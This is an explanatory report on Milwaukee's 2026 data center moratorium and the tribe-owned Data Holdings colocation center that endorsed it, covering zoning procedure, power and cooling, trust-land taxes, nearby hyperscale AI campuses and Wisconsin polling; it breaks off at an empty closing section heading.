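# Data Holdings and Milwaukee's data center moratorium

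## The company's endorsement and the terms needed to follow it

On 22 October 2026, the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM reported that Data Holdings, a local data center company, supports the city's moratorium of up to one year on building or enlarging data centers. Ryan Brooks, the company's general manager and chief technology officer, represented it in the report, Eddie Morales's *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium* (2026). Data Holdings belongs to the Forest County Potawatomi Community, a federally recognized tribe in Wisconsin, and has run a data center on the city's west side since 2013. Milwaukee's Common Council, the city's elected legislature, adopted the moratorium on 13 October. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications while officials write permanent rules.

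The endorsement drew notice because the moratorium restricts the company's own industry, generally stopping existing data centers from expanding as well as new ones from opening. A second reason emerged within weeks, when the city received an application to add 59,000 square feet to Data Holdings' 46,000-square-foot building under an exception in the moratorium. The city had received it by 9 November, as the local journalist Jeramey Jannene reported in *Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Whether the endorsement is consistent with the application depends on the kind of data center involved and the approvals Milwaukee requires for it.

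### Inside a data center

A data center is a building used mainly to house computers that store, process and transmit data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. The computers are servers, which do work for other computers over a network, and they stand in tall racks in rooms called server halls. Aaron Bilyeu, whose company Cloverleaf prepares data center sites near Milwaukee, described the interior to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, as "quiet, dark rooms and servers going blinky-blinky all day". He said most data centers employ 50 to 100 people in office jobs, who enter the halls only when something like a hard drive fails.

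Most of what neighbors might notice comes from the equipment around the servers. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so air handlers and chillers run day and night. Some cooling systems evaporate fresh water, while closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid. Brooks told Jannene that Data Holdings has a closed-loop system and consumes no water for cooling. Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the grid fails. Operators also test them from time to time, which makes noise and exhaust. Fiber-optic cables connect the building to the internet and to its customers.

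Milwaukee's zoning code did not define data centers before the moratorium. *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Heads To First Public Hearing* (Jannene, 2026) describes the definition the council considered. It covers a facility "used primarily" to operate or give access to computer and network equipment, including supporting offices, air handlers, generators, fuel storage, water cooling and utility equipment. Part of the wording closely follows an older entry in the code for indoor utility equipment that transmits "voice, data, text, internet, sound" or video.

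### Server rooms, colocation centers and hyperscale campuses

Milwaukee's definition of a data center excludes a server room that a hospital or an insurance company keeps for its own work, because the room serves another principal use on the same property. The city's zoning code, in *Additions to Milwaukee Code of Ordinances Volume 2* (City of Milwaukee, 2024), defines a principal use as a primary use of a site that is not accessory to any other use there. Whether a server room counts as a data center therefore depends on whom it serves, regardless of how many servers it holds or how much heat they give off.

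Madison, the state capital, has its own moratorium with a similar exclusion. The city's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* identifies about ten properties with a data center. Only three have one as a principal use, and all three are smaller than 10,000 square feet. The other seven support another business on the site, and three of those are in a larger size class, up to 50,000 square feet. The exclusion therefore appears to cover Madison's largest data centers.

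Data Holdings runs a colocation center, a shared data center where many customers rent space, power and network connections for their own computers. Sharing the site spares each customer the cost of its own generators and cooling machines. In September 2026, Brooks put the number of customers at about 80 and called the site a "public data center, not a hyperscaler", according to Jannene's *Commission Endorses Milwaukee Data Center Moratorium After Fiery Hearing* (2026). The customers include state agencies, schools, nonprofits, healthcare organizations and private businesses, according to the Data Holdings press release *Selected to support UW institutions* (2026). The company also sells disaster recovery (backup systems that a customer can switch to when its own fail) and managed infrastructure (equipment that the company looks after for customers).

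A hyperscale data center is a very large building or campus, usually for a single technology company and now often for AI. Two are under development near Milwaukee. In Mount Pleasant, to the south, the village board has approved up to 15 data centers for Microsoft, which had finished the first by June 2026 (Lehr, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, 2026). In Port Washington, to the north, Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI and Oracle on a 672-acre site (The Business News, *'Purely a proactive approach'*, 2026). By comparison, the property in Data Holdings' application is 2.46 acres.

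Milwaukee's pause covers both colocation centers and hyperscale campuses, at any size. Robert Bauman, the alderman whose district includes Data Holdings, objected to that breadth before the final vote, telling a council committee that "there are data centers and then there are data centers" (Jannene, 2026, *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Takes Key Step Forward*). Madison's planners advise that their zoning code cannot separate data centers that support AI models from those that do other work, so a city that wants to treat them differently has to use another criterion, usually size.

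### Floor area and megawatts

Floor area is the total area of a building's floors, in square feet. It suits zoning because it appears on the building plans and an inspector can check it. Madison's planners state that Wisconsin municipalities may legally regulate building size, lot size, the share of a lot that a use occupies and its distance from neighbors, but not how much electricity or water a data center uses. Their proposed rules therefore use floor area, with thresholds at 10,000 and 50,000 square feet and a maximum of 75,000.

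The other measure is electrical power. A data center's size in megawatts (millions of watts) is the rate at which it draws electricity, or could draw it at full load. Bilyeu told officials in Port Washington that new data centers often use up to 350 megawatts, which WPR equated to the needs of 280,000 households, more than the 231,000 in all of Milwaukee. In a draft moratorium ordinance, Savannah, Georgia, set the threshold for a "large-scale" data center at ten megawatts of designed capacity, or roughly 8,000 households at the same rate of 1.25 kilowatts each.

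A rule based only on floor area would treat data centers of the same size alike, even though the power they draw per square foot varies widely. A 50,000-square-foot building of ordinary business servers averaging 100 watts per square foot needs 5 megawatts, about as much as 4,000 households. A building of the same size filled with densely packed AI chips averaging 600 watts per square foot needs 30 megawatts, about as much as 24,000 households.

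There is still a case for capping floor area. Madison's planners believe that their caps, together with limits on location, would limit mechanical equipment and so keep noise to the level of similarly sized buildings already in the city. That is plausible for noise but less convincing for electricity, since an operator can switch to servers that use more power without enlarging the building.

Milwaukee's recent experience loosely supports the same point. A plan for a 19,000-square-foot AI-focused data center in a vacant Walmart met sustained opposition in 2026, while Data Holdings has operated more than twice that floor area for over a decade and, according to Bauman, has never drawn a complaint. Size was a poor guide to controversy in these two cases, but we cannot tell which building would have had the greater impact, because the developer dropped the Walmart plan before construction.

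### How Milwaukee changes its zoning

Milwaukee's zoning consists of a text and a map, according to the City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Information*. The text defines land uses and the standards for each, and the map assigns every property to a district. The moratorium went through the procedure for changing the text, which is described below as the zoning code set it out in June 2024.

1. A member of the Common Council introduces an ordinance as its sponsor, and others may join as cosponsors. The city clerk sends it to the Zoning Code Technical Committee and the City Plan Commission at the same time.
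2. The Zoning Code Technical Committee has four members. The chair comes from the Legislative Reference Bureau, the council's research office, and the others represent the city's lawyers and its departments of City Development and Neighborhood Services. They have 30 days to report on three things: whether the change is legal and enforceable, whether the city can administer it efficiently, and whether it matches the format of the code. Whether the change is good policy is outside their remit.
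3. The City Plan Commission, an appointed body that advises the council, holds a public hearing, receives a report from the Department of City Development and makes a recommendation.
4. The council's Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee considers both reports and makes its own recommendation. If the technical committee misses its 30 days, the council committee may go ahead without it.
5. The full council approves the ordinance, rejects it or sends it back to the committee. A "down zoning", the state's term for a change that reduces the density or the uses that an owner may build, needs two-thirds of all members.
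6. The mayor signs or vetoes the ordinance. Milwaukee enacts its ordinances in the name of "The Mayor and Common Council", the opening words of City of Milwaukee's *A substitute ordinance relating to zoning regulations for solar energy systems* (2014) among others.

A council committee had to postpone its vote on the pause because state law requires a public hearing first, CBS 58 reported in *Milwaukee Common Council committee postpones vote on proposed data center moratorium*. The pause then went before the technical committee on 10 August, the commission on 28 September, the council committee on 6 October and the full council on 13 October.

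A property owner usually starts a change to the map by applying to have a site moved to a different district. The technical committee plays no part. The commission and the council committee each hold a public hearing, and the council committee must notify owners within at least 200 feet. Before approving the change, the council has to find that it is consistent with the city's comprehensive plan, its long-range guide to development, and will not harm public health, safety or welfare. The City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Map Change* gives the usual duration as three to three and a half months. An owner whose application is denied generally has to wait a year before trying again.

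### Three routes to approval

Changing the rules is separate from getting a particular building approved under them. If a company wants to turn an empty 30,000-square-foot warehouse in Milwaukee into a colocation center while no moratorium is in force, the next step depends on how the zoning code classifies data centers in the warehouse's district.

If the code permits data centers outright, the company takes its plans to the city's Development Center, where staff check them against the code and issue the permits without a zoning hearing or a council vote. As long as the plans meet the written standards, a neighbor who dislikes the project has few grounds to challenge it.

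If data centers are a special use in that district, the company has to go to the Board of Zoning Appeals. A special use is one the city finds generally acceptable in a district but wants to review case by case. The City of Milwaukee's *Special Use Appeals* lists four points that the company must address in a statement: public health, safety and welfare; the use, value and enjoyment of nearby property; traffic and pedestrian safety; and consistency with the comprehensive plan. The board can then approve the warehouse, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on when the company may test its generators. Building Advantage, one of the groups that opposed the moratorium, wanted the city to rely on this kind of review instead.

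If the district does not allow data centers at all, the company can ask the council to rezone the warehouse site as a detailed planned development, a zoning district written for one site. The company submits the building design and site plan, and the proposal goes through public hearings at the commission and the council committee before the full council votes. Once the council approves, those plans become the zoning for the site. A later change needs either an amendment, with new public hearings, or a minor modification. A minor modification needs the same approvals without the public hearings and takes about two and a half to three months, according to the City of Milwaukee's *Planned Development Districts*.

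The routes differ mainly in whether city staff, a board or elected politicians decide. In summer 2026, officials discussed a draft of Milwaukee's permanent rules that would have assigned data centers to these routes by floor area. Smaller ones would have been allowed under certain conditions, mid-sized ones would have gone to the board, and the largest would have gone to the council for a site-specific zoning change. Under such rules, a difference of a few thousand square feet can determine whether a project faces a public vote.

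The moratorium still allows developers to seek approval through a detailed planned development. Data Holdings' building is already in a detailed planned development district, so an addition as large as the one it proposed would have needed the council's approval even without the moratorium.

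## 2012 to 2025: a tribe-owned data center in a Milwaukee neighborhood

Data Holdings' building stands on the former campus of Concordia College, about three miles west of downtown Milwaukee. The Forest County Potawatomi Community now calls the 11-acre site the Wgema Campus. The US government has held title to the land in trust for the tribe since 1990, according to the news site Indianz.com's *Forest County Potawatomi Tribe to open $36M data center* (2012). The tribe's reservation is in northern Wisconsin, but the Potawatomi lived along Lake Michigan until the US government forced many of them out after the 1833 Treaty of Chicago, as Drescher (2020), a lawyer for the tribe, recounted in a presentation to the US Department of Energy.

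### Income beyond gaming

The tribe, which runs a casino a few miles from the campus, developed the data center to earn money from something other than gambling. Its business arm, the Potawatomi Business Development Corporation (now Potawatomi Ventures), was responsible for investing in other industries. In January 2012 the corporation announced a two-story, 45,000-square-foot data center that would cost $36 million. Pepi Randolph, its chief executive at the time, described the project as a way to "diversify the tribes' portfolio beyond gaming" in a statement carried by the trade magazine Mission Critical.

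The corporation had concluded from three feasibility studies that there was a gap in the market. Milwaukee's existing data centers were small, and southeastern Wisconsin had none at Tier III, an industry grade that means staff can maintain any critical system without interrupting service to customers. The campus had access to several fiber-optic carriers and more than one source of electricity, and the studies found no nearby hazard likely to cut off either. The tribe's government and its Milwaukee businesses would use the building too.

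Construction began on 7 May 2012, after a tribal blessing ceremony. The corporation wanted medium-sized and large businesses as tenants, each taking at least 1,000 square feet, according to Mission Critical's *Construction Begins on Milwaukee Data Center*. The first tenant it identified was the Milwaukee Institute, a nonprofit that supplied computing power for research. Several others had signed letters of intent.

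Data Holdings opened in May 2013, with Wisconsin's governor and Milwaukee's mayor in attendance. Wisconsin Public Radio and FOX6's *Dignitaries to mark grand opening of $33 million data center* both put the cost at $33 million. Native Business' *Data Centers*, a magazine article from about 2019, estimates the total for all phases at $36 million. The lower figure may leave out later work.

When the data center opened, its first major tenant was an Illinois company and ten people worked in the building. Staffing has stayed at about that level. Kirchen reported in a Milwaukee Business Journal profile, *Data Holdings' Ryan Brooks an early adopter still on the cutting edge*, that Brooks had a team of eight in about early 2025. Randolph said in 2012 that the project would create local jobs, but a later chief executive of the corporation, Kurt O'Bryan, told Native Business that Data Holdings "was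 never built to create jobs". O'Bryan called it an investment and a service that local businesses needed.

### How a colocation company earns money

A colocation company spends heavily on its building, electrical equipment and cooling before it earns anything. After that, each new customer adds little to its costs apart from electricity, so its profit depends largely on how much of its space and power it has rented out. O'Bryan warned other tribes that the capital costs were extremely high and the returns slow. O'Bryan said that after four years Data Holdings was producing "significant income" for the tribe, but did not give an amount.

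Customers generally rent cabinets (lockable racks for servers), fenced-off cages or whole suites. They pay extra for power and often for each cable that links their equipment to another network in the building. Data Holdings also earns money from cloud hosting, in which customers use the company's servers instead of their own.

The company seems to have moved from its original wholesale model, in which a few tenants each lease a large block of space, toward smaller customers. Data Center Map's directory entry *Data Holdings Milwaukee* lists 25,000 square feet for customers' equipment when fully built out. At the original minimum of 1,000 square feet per tenant, that would hold at most 25 tenants, and every published customer count is at least twice that number.

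In about 2019, the company opened a suite that fits the change. Customers rent it by the cabinet, and it has room for 250 cabinets drawing 2 to 25 kilowatts each, according to BizTimes' *Data Holdings expands Milwaukee data center*. BizTimes gave its size as 7,500 square feet, while Native Business gave 9,000 and a design load of 2.5 megawatts. That load averages 10 kilowatts per cabinet, about as much as eight households use. The company fitted out existing space for the suite and did not enlarge the building.

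### Why customers pay for continuous power

A power outage stops everything that depends on a customer's servers, and a sudden one can also damage data the servers are writing. A power supply that works 99.9% of the time fails for almost nine hours a year. For a hospital or a state agency, an outage of that length could cost far more than the rent on a few cabinets.

To protect against outages, Data Holdings receives electricity from the utility's substations over separate routes and feeds it into two electrical systems that run at the same time, according to the company's *Milwaukee's Premier Data Center*. The industry calls this arrangement 2N because the site has twice the equipment it needs to carry the load. A typical server has two power supplies, one plugged into each system, so it keeps running if either system fails. If both utility feeds fail, batteries briefly carry the load until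 the emergency generators start.

TSR Solutions, an IT company, ran a data center in downtown Milwaukee before moving to Data Holdings. Its director of business development praised Data Holdings' reliability in a testimonial for the company's *Sustainability Report 2026* (2026). In the same report, Data Holdings says the site has had 100% uptime and no power interruptions since it opened, but the company is the only source for that record.

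### The customers

Published counts of Data Holdings' customers do not form a clear trend:

| Date | Customers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | About 130 | Native Business |
| About early 2025 | About 50 directly, and hundreds through other IT companies | Kirchen |
| September 2026 | About 80 | Jannene |

The company may have lost customers after 2019, or it may have changed how it counted them. Many businesses hire a managed service provider to run their computer systems, and the provider rents the space at Data Holdings. A count could include those businesses or only the provider. If the two most recent figures both cover direct customers, the number grew by more than half in under two years.

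Growth of that kind would match Brooks's prediction in Kirchen's profile. The building was then running at about two-thirds of capacity, and Brooks expected it to be full within a year because new customers were arriving and existing ones needed more power for AI. The company's website advertises cabinets of up to 30 kilowatts for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. Data Holdings is therefore a shared data center with some AI computing, though it was not built for AI.

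The company keeps most of its customers' names private, but in about 2019 O'Bryan identified the State of Wisconsin as its largest client. Data Holdings says that relationship began when the company was founded in 2013, and in November 2026 it announced that it would also support University of Wisconsin institutions.

### The Milwaukee Internet Exchange

In September 2025 the Milwaukee Internet Exchange moved into the building. At an internet exchange, separate networks, such as those of internet providers and universities, connect to shared equipment and pass traffic directly to one another. Without one, an email from a Milwaukee office to someone across the street who uses another provider might travel to Chicago and back. A direct connection can also save both networks from paying a larger one to carry the traffic.

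Volunteers have run the exchange as a nonprofit since 2011, according to its website, MKEIX. Potawatomi Ventures announced in *Data Holdings Is New Home to the Milwaukee Internet Exchange* (2025) that Data Holdings gives the exchange free space, power and network connections, and doesn't charge customers for the cable that links them to the exchange. The arrangement helps the region, but Data Holdings also has a commercial reason for it, because the exchange makes its building more attractive to businesses that want fast local connections.

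The exchange is small. The Internet Society's *The Milwaukee Internet Exchange* (2025) listed nine member networks that November, including the University of Wisconsin System. Two had left over the previous year and none had joined. The members' connections had a combined capacity of 143 gigabits per second, of which 100 belonged to one firm, Hoyos Consulting. Andrew Hoyos, the firm's namesake, is the exchange's managing partner.

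### Cooling, efficiency and electrical capacity

Data Holdings is the only source for most of the figures about its equipment, including those for water, efficiency and power. But in 2014 an outside body, the US Green Building Council, gave the building as a whole a Gold rating under LEED, a certification program for the environmental design of buildings. It was Wisconsin's first LEED Gold data center, according to Potawatomi Business Development Corporation's *New Potawatomi data center achieves US GBC LEED gold certification* (2014). The rating covered features such as recycled building materials and stormwater handling, so it does not by itself establish how much electricity or water the data center uses today.

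The closed-loop cooling system circulates glycol, a liquid that resists freezing, between the server halls and equipment that releases the heat outdoors. In cold weather the system uses "free cooling", in which outside air cools the glycol with little help from the chillers. Data Holdings' *Sustainable Data Center Infrastructure in Milwaukee* says that outside air never enters the halls. The company estimates that the system saves 3.2 million gallons of water a year, presumably compared with one that evaporates water. The usual drawback of a closed loop is that its chillers need more electricity in hot weather.

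Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a common measure of efficiency, is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Data Holdings reports a PUE of 1.28, which means that cooling and other overhead use 28 units of electricity for every 100 the computers use. The industry average in 2025 was 1.54, according to a survey the company cites. However, the company gave the same figure for its own PUE in 2014, a year after opening. Efficiency normally changes as a data center fills up and its equipment ages, so 1.28 may be a design value rather than a recent measurement.

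Data Holdings has published two figures for the site's electrical capacity. Its 2026 sustainability report gives "up to 7 megawatts", while the *Data Centers* page on its website gives 8.6 megawatts. Data Center Map lists 8.6 megawatts as the "fully built-out" power, which suggests that the site can supply 7 megawatts now and could supply 8.6 with more equipment. Seven megawatts would serve about 5,600 households.

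Neither figure is the amount of power the building actually draws. If the two-thirds of capacity that Brooks described in early 2025 referred to power, the load would have been between 4.7 and 5.7 megawatts. It has probably risen since if the number of customers has grown.

### The solar panels and the 2020 zoning amendment

Solar panels and a battery backup system occupy the lot immediately west of the data center. The city allowed them through a zoning amendment in 2020, but only for five years, while the tribe considered how to develop the site, Jannene reported. The panels were still there in November 2026. The city may have extended the permission, or the five years may have started after the amendment passed.

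The tribe had planned a 335-kilowatt ground-mounted solar array for the Wgema Campus with help from a federal grant, and Drescher still listed it in December 2020. By November 2023 the tribe had dropped the array from the grant and moved the capacity to other sites because of regulatory obstacles in Milwaukee, according to Hauber's *Forest County Potawatomi Community Scale Solar and New Community Center* (2023). The panels beside the data center therefore probably came from a separate project.

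Data Holdings uses the panels to run its own cloud servers and estimates that the panels prevent 115 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. If grid electricity causes about 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour, the panels produce roughly 190 megawatt-hours a year, or 22 kilowatts on average, which is about 0.3% of the building's 7-megawatt capacity. The company says its cloud runs entirely on solar power, which could be true only if the cloud is a very small part of the building's operations. Customers can choose renewable electricity for their own servers.

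The idea of a larger building also predates the dispute over data centers in Milwaukee, and it was public well before Brooks endorsed the moratorium. Around 2019, Native Business wrote that the site had room for another 40,000 square feet. In early 2025, Brooks told Kirchen that the company might double its floor space on the campus within five years.

### Taxes on trust land

Jannene reported that the data center pays no property tax because it stands on trust land. The tribe makes a payment in lieu of taxes to the city, but that payment is tied to the casino. A taxable building assessed at $33 million would owe $660,000 a year if the combined rate were 2%.

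Data Holdings also pays no Wisconsin sales or use tax on the electricity it uses on trust land, according to its entry in a commercial directory, *Data Holdings Data Center*. The company says on its website that it passes the savings from this and other exemptions on to customers. Electricity is a large expense for any data center, so the exemption gives Data Holdings an advantage over a competitor on nearby land not held in trust.

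A larger Data Holdings building on the campus would still generate no property tax and probably would not change a payment based on the casino. This weakens the common argument for allowing data centers, that they add expensive buildings to a city's tax base. Milwaukee could benefit in other ways, such as construction work and better internet connections, while the profits would go to the tribe.

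## 2023 to 2026: very large data centers arrive near Milwaukee

By May 2024, when Data Holdings had been open for 11 years, Microsoft was building an AI data center in Mount Pleasant on land once meant for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Vantage Data Centers and Meta have since begun building on a similar scale, Vantage in Port Washington and Meta in Beaver Dam, northwest of Milwaukee. By summer 2026, more than three-quarters of Wisconsin's registered voters thought the costs of large data centers outweighed the benefits.

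### Three campuses under construction

Microsoft's first Mount Pleasant data center, which the company calls Fairwater, occupies 315 acres. Workers began bringing its equipment online in April 2026, and it was fully operational by June, Lehr reported. Microsoft is building a second one next door and expects to finish it by 2028. The others that the village board approved in January 2026 could be built over the next decade. Before that approval, a company spokesperson said the campus would use 450 megawatts when complete, according to WPR's *Large data center may be coming to Port Washington*.

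The Port Washington project began with Cloverleaf, which buys land, connects it to the power grid and sells it to technology companies. Cloverleaf proposed a data center on more than 1,000 acres of farmland that a microchip maker had previously considered. The land was in the neighboring Town of Port Washington, so the city had to annex it first. Vantage's 672-acre site there is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large AI data centers. The site was still in its first phase in September 2026, with 2,500 to 2,800 union workers, according to *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash* (Schulz, 2026).

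Meta is also building a data center in Beaver Dam. The company expects it to support about 1,000 construction jobs, which suggests the project is smaller than the other two.

Other proposals failed. In autumn 2025 Microsoft dropped plans for a different Wisconsin site after community opposition. In February 2026 the village of DeForest, near Madison, rejected a data center proposed by the developer QTS. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, reported that the proposal covered 1,600 acres.

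### Data Holdings and Microsoft compared

Microsoft's data centers are much larger than Data Holdings'. The table compares the two companies by land and power, using Microsoft's Mount Pleasant site, and by floor area, using its older campus in Quincy, Washington. The Quincy figures come from a Seattle Times opinion article, *Seattle's data center moratorium*, which describes more than 20 buildings totaling over 2 million square feet.

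| Measure | Data Holdings | Microsoft | Calculation | Microsoft is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 2.46 acres | 315 acres (Fairwater) | 315 ÷ 2.46 | About 128 times |
| Power | 7 megawatts | 450 megawatts (Mount Pleasant campus) | 450 ÷ 7 | About 64 times |
| Floor area | 46,000 square feet | 2,000,000 square feet (Quincy campus) | 2,000,000 ÷ 46,000 | About 43 times |

At 1.25 kilowatts per household, 450 megawatts would serve 360,000 households, over one and a half times the number in Milwaukee.

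The power comparison is the most useful of the three, since land includes roads, parking and open ground. It is still approximate, because seven megawatts is the most Data Holdings' site can supply, not what it draws, and Microsoft's figure is an early estimate for a campus that includes more than Fairwater. Even if Fairwater accounted for only half of the 450 megawatts, it would use 32 times as much power as Data Holdings' building could.

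Quincy's two million square feet are divided among 20 buildings, so each averages about 100,000 square feet, only roughly twice the size of Data Holdings' building. A hyperscale campus is therefore large partly because it has so many buildings, and limiting the size of each building would not by itself prevent such a campus.

### Electricity and who pays for new supply

Demand for electricity in Wisconsin had leveled off before these projects, and even declined slightly, as homes, appliances and factories became more efficient, according to the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research group cited in the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*. Bloomberg projected in April 2025 that data centers' share of U.S. electricity demand would rise from 3.5% to 8.6% by 2035.

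A 450-megawatt campus adds a lot of demand to a power system that had stopped growing, and supplying it can require new power plants and transmission lines. A utility normally recovers their cost from its customers over decades. The dispute is about how much of that cost falls on households and other businesses.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on plants and lines for one data center, and has a million other customers. If the data center's rates cover the full cost, the other customers pay nothing extra. If the rates cover 80%, the others pay the remaining $20 million, an average of $20 a year each. If the data center closes early and its owner has no contractual obligation to keep paying, the others could have to pay the whole $100 million, or $100 a year each. Alanza Grawien, who sponsored a moratorium in the city of Sheboygan, raised this last risk with The Business News,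 asking what would happen if an AI crash led a company to abandon its site.

At a panel in February 2026, Microsoft vice president Rima Alaily listed paying "its own way" on electricity among the company's commitments to communities, according to In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*. The promise depends on what counts as the cost of serving Microsoft. For example, a new transmission line may serve both a data center and nearby towns. Approved rates and long-term contracts would protect other customers better than a company's pledge, because the utility can enforce them.

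Data centers can also lower other customers' bills if the utility has spare capacity, because a large new customer shares the fixed costs of the grid. That argument is stronger for a building like Data Holdings', which can probably use existing supply, than for a campus that needs new power plants.

### Water, noise and exhaust

The objection about water has weakened for the newest data centers. As part of the same set of promises, Microsoft has committed to closed-loop cooling, which Data Holdings already uses. Casey Bradley, Sheboygan's city administrator, told The Business News that the most serious concerns about water had been "relatively dispelled". The Policy Forum found that water demand in Wisconsin had leveled off, so many utilities may have room for a new customer. However, closed-loop cooling does not reduce the water that some power plants consume to generate a data center's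 electricity.

Bradley described noise as another major concern, and Patti Habeck, who runs the regional economic development group New North, said complaints about it had merit. Neither gave measurements. How much a neighbor hears depends on the distance, the cooling equipment and any sound barriers, so noise levels at one site are a weak guide to those at another.

Backup generators add noise and exhaust, and the number needed grows with the electrical load. If each diesel generator supplies 3 megawatts, backing up a full 7-megawatt load takes three, while backing up 450 megawatts takes 150. Operators also install spares, and some AI data centers back up only part of their load. Most generators run only during tests and power failures, so their annual emissions may be modest. Air quality would suffer most during a long outage, when all of them would run at once.

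### Construction and permanent jobs

The clearest local benefit so far is construction work. Chris Mambu Rasch, executive director of Building Advantage, told Schulz that the first phase in Mount Pleasant employed around 3,000 union workers at its peak, and that about 10,000 people worked there at some point over two years. Mambu Rasch expects similar numbers for the second phase and a peak of well over 4,000 workers in Port Washington. Building Advantage represents unions and contractors that profit from these projects, but the counts are plausible for sites of this size.

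State data are consistent with a construction boom but do not show how much of it is due to data centers. Wisconsin added 10,500 construction jobs between August 2025 and August 2026, which was 54% of its 19,400 new non-farm jobs. Scott Hodek, an economist at the state's Department of Workforce Development, said the agency could not separate out jobs tied to data centers, and that construction was growing "all across the board". The union workers in Port Washington in September would account for about a quarter of the increase if they had all filled new jobs, but the true share is probably lower because some would have moved from other construction sites.

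Far fewer people work at a data center once it opens. Microsoft says Fairwater has close to 550 full-time employees and could have about 250 more, or 800 in total, when the second data center is running. These numbers are well above the 50 to 100 that Bilyeu, Cloverleaf's chief development officer, considered typical, but they are small for 315 acres of industrial land.

Whether data centers create jobs elsewhere in the local economy is a separate matter. The Seattle Times article cites an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, D.C., of 93 counties that received their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. It reports these changes over five to six years:

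- Total private employment rose by 4% to 5%.
- Construction employment rose by 11%.
- Employment in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, rose by 22%.
- Wages rose by 3% to 4% after inflation.

The changes were largest in places with several data centers. The article attributes them to the data centers but does not describe the counties that Brookings used for comparison. The choice of comparison counties matters because companies may prefer to build in counties that were already growing.

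The timing also limits what the analysis can show about AI. A county counts toward the six-year estimates only if it has six years of data after its data center opened, so these longest-run estimates must come mostly from data centers that opened by about 2020, before the AI boom.

The percentages also may not apply to a city. In a rural county with 20,000 private jobs, an increase of 4% to 5% is 800 to 1,000 jobs. In a county with 400,000 private jobs, the same number would be an increase of at most 0.25%, so it would be barely noticeable in a place like Milwaukee.

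Skeptics have also drawn on Brookings's work. Patrick Miles, chairman of the Dane County Board, cited its February 2026 report on data centers and local prosperity when he raised concerns that developers exaggerate long-term benefits. The same report described Microsoft's Mount Pleasant project as a model of local cooperation. The two positions are compatible, because a community may gain much more by negotiating well than by accepting a developer's forecast.

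### Tax revenue

Property tax is the main financial reason for a community to accept a data center, because the buildings are valuable and need few public services. If a town has $100 million of taxable property and needs to raise $1 million, the tax rate is 1%. A data center worth another $100 million would cut the rate to 0.5% if the town's spending stayed the same.

Supporters often cite Quincy. Taxes from the ten largest taxpayers in the surrounding county rose by nearly 1,300% over two decades, to $54 million in 2025, according to The Seattle Times. That implies they started at about $4 million. Seven of those taxpayers are now data centers. The town has built a high school, a hospital and a fire station, and its property tax rates have fallen by about 70%.

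The increase in revenue is strong evidence that data centers can transform a small town's finances. It is weaker evidence for the article's suggestion that they also halved Quincy's poverty rate, since other changes in the town could have contributed. Most communities also could not expect to attract as many data centers as Quincy, where cheap hydropower drew an unusually large cluster.

In Port Washington, Mayor Ted Neitzke supported the project for similar reasons. The city had lost manufacturers, and he wanted businesses to pay more of the taxes that had shifted to homeowners. But he said the city would consider tax-increment financing for the site's sewer and water lines. Under such financing, the extra property tax from a development first repays the public cost of serving it, so schools and other local services may wait years for their share.

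The state also gives up some revenue through a sales and use tax exemption for data centers. Isthmus, citing the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, reported that this exemption was the only mention of data centers in Wisconsin's statutes in late 2025.

In a city, a data center also competes with other uses for scarce land. Madison's mayor, Satya Rhodes-Conway, told Isthmus that data centers pay property tax but that it was "hard to imagine" one as the best use of land there. Rhodes-Conway was more open to a multi-story building with closed-loop cooling that passed its waste heat to a neighbor. Minneapolis council member Elizabeth Shaffer, by contrast, argued that in a half-empty downtown, a data center could raise the value of an office tower that nobody else wanted.

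### Public opinion in Wisconsin

Public opinion turned against data centers while these projects were going up. Since October 2025, the Marquette Law School Poll, a long-running survey of Wisconsin voters, has asked whether the benefits of the large data centers under way in the state outweigh the costs. The table uses figures from the poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) to show the percentage of registered voters who thought the costs were greater.

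| Poll | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| February 2026 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| March 2026 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| July 2026 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| August 2026 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% |

In a Marquette Law School magazine article (2026), Charles Franklin, the poll's director, called the shift between October and February "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the survey's 14 years. The pollsters changed the question during that period. The October version mentioned that Microsoft had just dropped a project after local opposition, and later versions left this out. The change probably doesn't explain the rise in criticism, since a reminder of local opposition would be more likely to increase criticism in October than to reduce it.

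The August poll of 891 registered voters had a margin of error of four percentage points. It also found that 67% favored a ban on data center construction for at least a year, including 83% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Supporting a pause was therefore fairly safe for politicians of either party, especially in a Democratic city like Milwaukee.

However, only 5% of voters chose data centers as the issue that mattered most to them, while 43% chose inflation and the cost of living. Schulz correctly reported that data centers were a bigger issue for voters than abortion policy (4%), public schools (3%) and crime in their communities (1%), but these four issues came last on a list of ten. Martinez (2026), in *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election*, also contrasted voters' strong opposition to data centers with the low priority they gave the issue.

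Marquette's last survey before the November election ran from 14 to 22 October, starting the day after Milwaukee's council adopted its moratorium. Voters thought the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, was likely to do more about data centers than the Republican, Tom Tiffany, according to *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026).

The question about costs and benefits referred to "large data centers", so the answers do not show what people think of a colocation center like Data Holdings. The question about a ban did not mention size, so some of those who favored a ban may have had only hyperscale campuses in mind.

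### Pauses in other communities

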